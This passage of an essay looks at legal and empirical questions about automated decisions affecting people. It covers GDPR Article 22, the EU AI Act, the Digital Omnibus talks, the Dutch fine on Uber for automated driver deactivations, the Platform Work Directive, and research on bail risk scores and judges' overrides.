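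The officer becomes involved only after the refusal, and only because the applicant requested him. This arrangement is risky because people may not ask. In Robodebt's early trials, most people never made contact. An applicant who doesn't know that software refused her is even less likely to do so. Rijo notes that most people discover an automated decision by using their right of access, which lets them ask an organisation what data it holds on them and how it uses it.

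In the last row of the table she gets the best treatment and the fewest rights. That is reasonable if the officer did use his judgement. But it gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process and call the review meaningful, a claim an applicant will find hard to disprove. Regulators can inspect the process, as in the case of Uber, which was fined €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers.

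### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act deals with some of what Article 22 leaves out, because it also covers software that only advises. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness, sifts job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits.

Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

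This is close to the design claim, since it concerns what the officer knows and can do. For the electrician's officer, it might mean a screen that shows the income gap, warns that the model has no information about its cause, and lets him approve the loan without asking a superior. But warning officers about automation bias doesn't eliminate it, and experiments have repeatedly found reviewers who defer to machines. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case, so a bank could buy a well-designed system and still give its officers thirty seconds.

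Article 86 gives a person a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a decision's main elements and the part a high-risk system played in it. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not rest solely on that output, so the electrician could ask for an explanation even when an officer had read her file and phoned her. Article 86 gives her no right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

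She will have to wait for most of this. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that on 13 May member states' ambassadors confirmed a deal to amend the Act, and SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, dates the amendment's adoption to 29 June. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it probably won't apply until the same dates.

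### From a right to a permission

The amendment to the AI Act was one half of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the burden of EU digital law. The other half would change the GDPR, including Article 22. The Commission wanted to replace the article's wording about a right with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" on the three existing grounds. It also wanted the contract ground to apply even if a human could have taken the decision.

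Critics saw the first change as more than a matter of drafting, even though the grounds and safeguards would have stayed much the same. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban in order to make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that such decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

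The change to the contract ground has the clearer practical effect. At present, the bank that handles a dozen van loans a month has trouble showing that it needs software to decide them. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that an officer could have read the electrician's file would no longer count against the bank.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first rejected both changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their removal from an early compromise text. By April the country chairing the Council had put part of the proposal back. Its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), describes a version that keeps the right, the prohibition and the limited exceptions in Article 22, but clarifies in recital 38 that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be taken without software.

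The Council of the EU's draft of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), follows the same plan. Its recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This test compares only automated methods, whereas the regulators' test also lets a human officer count as the less intrusive option. The electrician would formally keep her right, but the bank could get round it more easily. The recital would not bind a court, but judges often use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary".

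The Council formally agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). None of Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and SCL lists a change to Article 22 among the main points. This is consistent with a text that leaves the right in place and loosens only the recital, but it doesn't settle whether the text does so, because the Council changed its mind on other provisions during the year. For example, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the October text includes an article on using personal data for AI, which the April draft had deleted.

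None of this is law yet. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) still described the negotiations as waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the privacy rules, which the campaign group noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. According to noyb, as reported by The Paypers, most of the centre-right European People's Party leans towards looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. In March, EU leaders asked for agreement by the end of 2026, but Lewis Silkin now gives the end of 2027 as the target.

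### Before the refusal or after it

Supporters of a looser rule reasonably argue that a strict reading of "necessary" leaves very little of the contract ground, because a person could in principle take almost any decision that software takes. A lender that wants to answer online applicants within a minute then has to rely on doubtful consent or hire people to approve refusals. If those people have no time to think, their review doesn't help the applicants. An openly automated refusal, followed by a quick appeal to someone with the authority to overturn it, might serve the electrician better than a refusal that a tired officer confirms without thinking.

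Businesses also complain about uncertainty. In May BSA, which represents software companies, accused the Council of rolling back the simplification of the GDPR by deleting key Commission proposals. In June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that the Council was trimming the law, lengthening the recitals and giving more power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. The criticism covers the whole package, but Article 22 is a good example, because a bank that relied on recital 38 would still not know whether a regulator or a court would agree.

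Britain has already made the larger change. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three grounds, unless they use sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which puts the regulators' standard into the statute. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

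A British electrician refused credit by software therefore has much the same remedies as one in the EU whose bank relies on the contract ground. But her bank no longer has to justify using software alone before it refuses her. That requirement, which is also at stake in the Omnibus, protects even people who never appeal. A right to human review on request corrects few mistakes if few of the people wrongly refused ask for one. The case for loosening the requirement would be much stronger if lenders had to publish how many people they refuse automatically, how many ask for a review and how many reviews succeed.

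The Omnibus would also change the right of access, which matters for the same reason. The Commission proposed to let organisations refuse or charge for requests they consider abusive. EDRi argued that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling. The Council's June draft requires the organisation to show that the requester's intention is abusive. It also eases the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations, but not for organisations that take automated decisions under Article 22.

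The present rules still apply while the negotiations continue, and the Platform Work Directive gives workers on digital platforms further protection. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, has chosen recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, when national authorities will each examine the issue in their own countries. Employers who use software to sift applications are among the most likely to say that a human makes the final choice. The authorities can ask to see how long that person spends on each rejected candidate.

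## Uber drivers dismissed by software

A company that says a human makes the final decision may have to prove it. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that staff in Kraków investigated each case in which its software flagged a driver for possible fraud. In April 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because software had blocked drivers' accounts with no human involvement.

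### From a flag to a blocked account

Uber drivers get their passengers through an app, so a driver whose account Uber deactivates loses that income at once. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes the system that the AP found in use between 2018 and 2022. Software monitored drivers' behaviour and their passenger ratings, and deactivated an account when the data suggested fraud or the ratings fell too low. It handled every step from gathering the information to carrying out the decision.

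Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of suspected fraud. The software flagged some drivers as having taken unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and others as having accepted trips they did not intend to complete. In both cases it had to infer the driver's motive from what the driver did. A driver avoiding a closed road may follow much the same route as one inflating the fare, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask the driver.

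Low ratings raise a different problem. They come from people, but each passenger judges only a single trip. Under the system the AP describes, nobody decided whether the driver should keep the work.

| Reason | Consequence | What the AP found | What Uber says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary block | Software decided alone | These blocks were usually brief |
| Suspected fraud | Permanent deactivation | Not among the published findings | A person always reviewed the case |
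| Low ratings | Temporary block | Software decided alone | Its policies include human review |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent deactivation | Software sometimes decided alone | It never automated these decisions |

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. In the Amsterdam case, according to WageIndicator's summary in *April 2023*, Uber told drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had broken their contracts by committing fraud. Nobody from the company spoke to them or heard their side. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber called the decision final, with no possibility of reactivation. An accusation of fraud without details is hard to answer, as the Dutch parents had found with their childcare benefit.

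### Six years from complaint to fine

The fine followed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it with CNIL, France's data protection authority, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the complaint covered the deactivations, the information drivers received and the transfer of their data outside the EU. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and consulted CNIL throughout.

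The same complaint led to three fines. The AP imposed €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. The third fine came in its decision on deactivations, dated 17 August 2026, which it made public four days later. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next" and that a human being should have looked at the deactivation decisions first.

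Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 is the only GDPR fine larger than Uber's. PPC Land calculates that Uber's fine is about 1.85 per cent of its worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 complainants and confirms that Uber has stopped the conduct.

The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

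### What Uber disputes

Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings.

One press report seems inconsistent with that denial. According to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026), Uber said that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. But this is a journalist's paraphrase, and the denial in Reuters is more explicit. The point will have to be settled on appeal, using Uber's records.

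Uber also says that few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of several and leaves out everyone the software temporarily blocked for suspected fraud. If those 126 were the only drivers affected, the fine would come to about €6.5 million each, which would look excessive. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, and PPC Land both indicate that the AP has published no total, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the number was small. The split of the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers isn't public either.

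The amount may well change. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Uber is also still fighting the 2023 and 2024 fines.

A separate lawsuit concerns whether the same rule covers pay. WIE International, a foundation suing on behalf of drivers in seven countries, argues that Uber's software makes unlawful automated decisions when it sets the payment for each ride and chooses who is offered it. The extract of its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, includes a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The claimant commissioned this estimate, and the data came from access requests, so the drivers in it may not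 be typical. If the claim succeeds, it will affect decisions that software makes about every driver many times a day, too many for any company to realistically have a person make each one.

### The reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on 4 April 2023, two about Uber and one about Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported the drivers, most of whom were from London. The drivers were asking for information about the software, and the law gave them a right to an account of its logic only if the decisions were solely automated. Their right to that account from Uber therefore depended on what part its staff in Kraków played in the decisions.

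Uber said that its Risk team investigated by hand whenever it received a fraud signal. The court wanted evidence that this made a difference. It found no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then decided the case on the basis of that conversation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* summarises the outcome as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

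The court's test seems a good one. A reviewer who sees only the data that produced the flag can check whether the software read it correctly, but can't learn about the closed road. Contacting the driver is the step most likely to reveal a fact the software lacks. It also leaves records, which a court can ask for instead of guessing what the reviewer was thinking. The test isn't perfect, because a reviewer could clear many drivers from the file alone, without phoning them. Uber could have answered that by showing how often its team overrode the software, but it apparently produced no such numbers.

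The ruling and the fine also cover different decisions. The court dealt with dismissals for fraud, which Uber claimed humans had reviewed but failed to prove it. The AP's published findings on fraud concern only the temporary blocks, where it found no human involvement. The fine therefore gives no guidance on how much a human reviewer must do, which is the harder problem for most employers.

The Ola case was mainly about disclosure. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted to see a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides. A lower court had already ruled partly in their favour in March 2021. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge no court had previously found workers subject to automated decision-making in the GDPR's sense (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

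In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on all three judgments, Metikoš (2023) reports that the appeal court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose which factors the software took into account and roughly how much each counted. In the Ola judgment, the court said the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Both companies pleaded trade secrecy, but the court held that this couldn't justify withholding everything.

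Metikoš calls the result a partial victory. The court held that the right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, so it doesn't cover a driver when a person makes the final decision, even if an algorithm played a crucial part. An Austrian regulator had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Metikoš prefers that reading, and the Dutch benefit scandal supports him, because parents whose files an official had reviewed needed an explanation as much as anyone else.

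The drivers did not get their explanation quickly after winning in court. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order concerning two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. According to the union's own account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the court set penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

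### A human being must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter than the GDPR about dismissals. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The directive has none of the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent, and it also covers short suspensions.

This could delay urgent suspensions. If a passenger reports an assault, software can block the driver within seconds, but under the directive the platform needs someone on duty to do it. Uber can probably afford that, and safety reports are probably a small share of all flags. A small delivery platform may find it harder to keep someone on duty overnight.

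Under Article 11, the platform must then give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and provide a trained contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If it finds that the decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. These duties also cover decisions that software only "supported", which closes the gap Metikoš complained of. Platforms must also protect the staff who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, which gives some protection to reviewers who override it more often than their employer would like.

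Articles 10 and 11 each have a weak point. Article 10 requires a human to take the decision but does not specify what that person must read or whom they must hear, so a platform could set up another team like the one in Kraków and claim to comply. Courts could apply the Amsterdam test to such a team, but someone would have to sue first. Article 11 excludes workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, roughly self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform. Platforms usually classify their drivers as self-employed, so they have a reason to argue that the exclusion applies. Article 10 would still protect those drivers.

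EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met it. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) had listed the same countries except Lithuania. It also reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had admitted the country would be late.

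The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take a country that misses the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different directive. Until national law changes, drivers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although they keep their rights under the GDPR.

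Implementing the directive on time doesn't guarantee workers much protection. Estonia chose to implement only the required minimum, though its economy minister, Erkki Keldo, promised that platforms would have to justify blocking an account. He told ERR News, in *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, that an algorithm must not take away a person's livelihood. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive to weaken labour law in other sectors.

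### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Verdier objected that no person at Uber had looked at the dismissals. Researchers can test whether people subject to such decisions mind this, and why.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud as they read invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion. In the case closest to Uber's, the computer froze a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. The paper's title comes from a participant who complained that the system ignored the actual ability of the man it was judging. Another said there was "no sense of negotiation", and several thought the computer should have had more information about the person.

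Other participants were content. One said the computer had reasoned much as he would have. Some accepted a refusal if the explanation showed the applicant what to change, such as earning £2,000 more or asking for a smaller loan. One found it hard to call a computer unfair, since it only does what people tell it.

The team then ran two online experiments to see whether the style of explanation mattered. In the first, 325 people each saw either no explanation or a single style throughout, and the style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In the second, 65 people compared four styles for the same refusal. They tended to prefer being told what would have changed the result, and disliked being told that a similar past customer had turned out badly. Drivers usually see one notice from one company, so the first experiment is closer to their position. It suggests a better-worded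 notice won't do much to make a dismissal feel fair.

The study can't show that people mind decisions by software more than decisions by officials, because every case ended badly and no group read about a human making the same decision. The researchers had also planned to ask about dignity and respect, but dropped most of those questions because people in early tests found them hard to apply to a computer. The evidence on dignity therefore consists of remarks from 19 people about fictional people.

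Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) compared people's reactions online to four decisions at work, each described as made by either a manager or an algorithm. For the "mechanical" decisions, assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, participants found the two equally fair and trustworthy. For hiring and evaluating staff, they found the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about it. Some described being evaluated by a machine as dehumanising, and many doubted that an algorithm had the intuition for the job. These results suggest that drivers would mind automated dismissal more than automated ride allocation. However, the lawsuit over ride allocation shows that people also object to mechanical decisions when they think those decisions cost them money.

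Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, looked for the cause of such reactions. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in a large organisation, participants judged personnel decisions made by an algorithm less fair than identical decisions made by a human. They assumed that the algorithm had left out context and qualities that are hard to measure. That assumption isn't always correct, but it probably was in Uber's case, since nobody had asked the drivers for their side.

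People sometimes prefer automated decisions to human ones. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) surveyed a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands, using scenarios from the media, health and the courts. Participants worried about automated decisions in general, but often rated specific ones as good as or better than those of human experts. A driver who suspects that a manager dislikes foreigners might reasonably prefer the software.

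More recent evidence comes from workers, though it doesn't isolate the effect of software. Europinione reports a Eurofound study from November 2026 in which more than 40 per cent of platform workers described intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like incentives. But in Estonia, the researcher Kaire Holts told ERR News that the couriers and drivers she interviewed were overworked but believed they had a lot of autonomy.

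### Feeling dehumanised and being wronged

None of these studies can establish that an automated dismissal wrongs a driver. Suppose a reviewer phones a driver who has been padding fares, listens to his explanation, checks it against the traffic reports and dismisses him. The driver may still feel that a computer reduced him to a number, but on the Kantian view he has little to complain about, because someone treated him as a person who could give reasons.

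Conversely, a driver whom software blocks for an hour may assume the app is faulty and never learn that he had been accused of fraud. He feels nothing in particular, yet the company has acted on the accusation without letting him answer it. Such cases may be common. According to PPC Land, an AP survey from April 2026 found that almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in when software decides about them.

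Feelings are still useful evidence when they point to something that others can check. An employer can investigate a complaint that nobody asked why the driver left the route, but a complaint that the machine is cold gives it little to investigate. The failure to ask would be just as serious if a human manager were responsible.

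## Risk scores for judges deciding on bail

Uber's drivers complained that nobody had asked for their side of the story. Asking helps only if the person who asks then makes a better decision, and the strongest objection to having people make decisions is that experts often don't. For seventy years researchers have compared professionals' predictions of what people will do with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules have usually been at least as accurate.

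Bail is a good test of this objection. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home or must first deposit money, which often means jail for someone who can't pay. The decision depends largely on whether the defendant would return to court and stay out of trouble. Courts can check this later for the people they release.

### Experts against formulas

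In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them in the same way every time. He found about twenty studies that had tried both, for instance to predict who would break parole, and the formula did about as well or better in all but one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

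Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The electrician's broken wrist is a fact of this kind. But experts also overrule formulas because of facts that matter much less than they think, and these mistakes can outnumber the cases where they are right to overrule.

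Algorithms sometimes predict reoffending only slightly better than people do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who recruited 400 people online, gave them short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. These amateurs were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. When the paper's team repeated the experiment, they got a similarly close result, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of data. The gap was widest when the researchers stopped giving participants immediate feedback on whether each guess was right, which judges rarely get either.

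*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing if he had been released. The researchers couldn't assume that he would have behaved like a released defendant with the same record, because the judge may have seen something in court that isn't in the record.

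Their solution relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although they see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 miss a hearing but only 9 of the algorithm's 80 do, the algorithm chose better. The researchers don't have to guess how the algorithm's 80 would have behaved, because the lenient judge released them all.

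"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates what would happen if an algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail, because those outcomes can't be observed. It found large gains in a simulation that replaced the judges' decisions with the algorithm's ranking. The algorithm could there cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more failures to appear. A later study of New York by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, described by Courthouse News, estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't show how many judges predict well.

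### How a record becomes a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is much simpler than the New York algorithm. More than 40 American jurisdictions have adopted it, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses nine factors, covering the defendant's age, current charge, criminal history and past court attendance, and leaves out race and gender. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the points for each factor.

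Suppose the police arrest a 30-year-old roofer for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending and an old conviction. Eight months ago he missed a hearing because his daughter was in hospital. His points for failure to appear are as follows.

| Factor | Possible points | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | 1 |
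| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

Software converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. It also calculates a second score for the chance of a new arrest, which gives anyone aged 22 or younger two points for their age. If the risk of violence is high, the software adds a flag. Local rules then turn these results into a recommendation about release.

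Half of the roofer's points come from the missed hearing, and the formula doesn't account for why he missed it. But the judge can see where the points came from. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the result for every factor on each report and forbids them to merge the three scores into one. The roofer's lawyer can therefore spot an error in his record, and the judge can ask about the missed hearing. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits had no such information. The score still isn't fully understandable in the sense the loan officer needed, because a number from 1 to 6 doesn't show how often people with that number miss court.

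### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By early 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared, as judges returned to their old habits. She also found that the total number of people leaving jail before trial rose only slightly, and that missed hearings and new arrests increased.

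The scores may not have caused even the initial change. Kentucky's judges had seen risk scores before June 2011, but that month they also began to receive an explicit recommendation to be lenient with defendants below a certain score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In marginal cases the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, although it gave judges no new information about the defendant's risk. Albright thinks it made mistakes less damaging to the judges. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official tool recommended leniency.

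That is a problem for the claim that software should inform judges and leave decisions to them, because here the software changed decisions without informing anybody. In Kentucky it probably kept some people out of jail. Elsewhere the same pressure has favoured detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This isn't automation bias, since these judges follow the scores only when it suits them.

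Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial, which gives clearer evidence than a change in the law. For two and a half years, the county randomly assigned whether the official at a defendant's first hearing saw the PSA report. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found that the report had little overall effect on decisions. It also found hints that the report made the official more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

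*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge could require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature alone.

| Share of cases | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

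Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it slightly more often, but they set cash bail about as often and were no more accurate. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it released someone on a signature bond who would behave, or set cash bail for someone who would not. They couldn't observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but because cases were randomised, the groups with and without the recommendation contained about the same share of people who would misbehave. Any difference in misconduct among those released on a signature bond therefore had to come from the judges' choices.

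The PSA would have done worse alone than the judge did, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. How much worse depends on how bad one thinks that mistake is. For missed hearings, the judge did better if unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. Below that, the data were inconclusive. For new violent crime, the judge did better even if unnecessary bail counted as only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model, and found it too harsh as well, though that result is weak evidence about the much stronger models that exist now.

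The Dane County trial and the New York study tested different things, so their results need not conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could rank defendants better than New York judges when both released the same number. The Dane County trial tested a simple formula together with the county's own cut-off for recommending bail, which was stricter than the judge. A county could change the cut-off without changing the scores. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026), which reviews the wider literature, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. McDowell's *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind* (2025) reports that high-stakes decisions made with AI help are often no better than those made without it, although people in a simulated hiring experiment did best when the algorithm advised them only when they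 were likely to be unsure or wrong.

### The arithmetic of overrides

If a prediction can only be yes or no, overriding it always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. The accuracy of the judge and the machine together is therefore

joint accuracy = machine accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with each term measured as a share of all cases. Suppose the machine gets 85 of 100 cases right. The judge overrides it in 20 cases, 6 of them correctly and 14 wrongly. Together they get 85 + 6 − 14 = 77 right, so the judge has made the result worse.

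This judge did find the machine's errors at twice the rate of chance. If she had picked her 20 overrides at random, about 3 would have fallen on the machine's 15 errors and 17 on its correct answers, and joint accuracy would have been 85 + 3 − 17 = 71. Her overrides still lowered accuracy, because overrides raise it only if more than half of them are correct. As machines improve, they make fewer errors, and a judge needs better reasons to overrule them.

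Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025). Their data covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Some judges may have wanted to release more people than the tool's designers did, which isn't a prediction error. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated what detained defendants would have done if released from the records of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

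On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. The two groups overrode it about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so counting overrides would not show a court which judges were good at them.

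The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, which is a clear case of human judges treating a person as an example of a type.

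Angelova and colleagues' figures for individual judges were too imprecise for courts to use them to let the best 10 per cent override the tool and bind everyone else to it. Their estimate of the overall share of good judges was more reliable. Good and bad judges had similar experience and politics. One visible difference was that the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that isn't enough to decide who gets discretion. Teaching judges which facts matter looks more practical, although the researchers didn't test whether it works.

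The override formula also counts every error equally. Suppose all 20 of the judge's overrides released people whom the machine would have jailed. Six people avoided jail they didn't need, and 14 missed a hearing. If a needless stay in jail is more than about 2.3 times (14 ÷ 6) as bad as a missed hearing, the judge did more good than harm even though accuracy fell. A court can't work out from the data how much worse a needless stay in jail is than a missed hearing.

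### A secret score at sentencing

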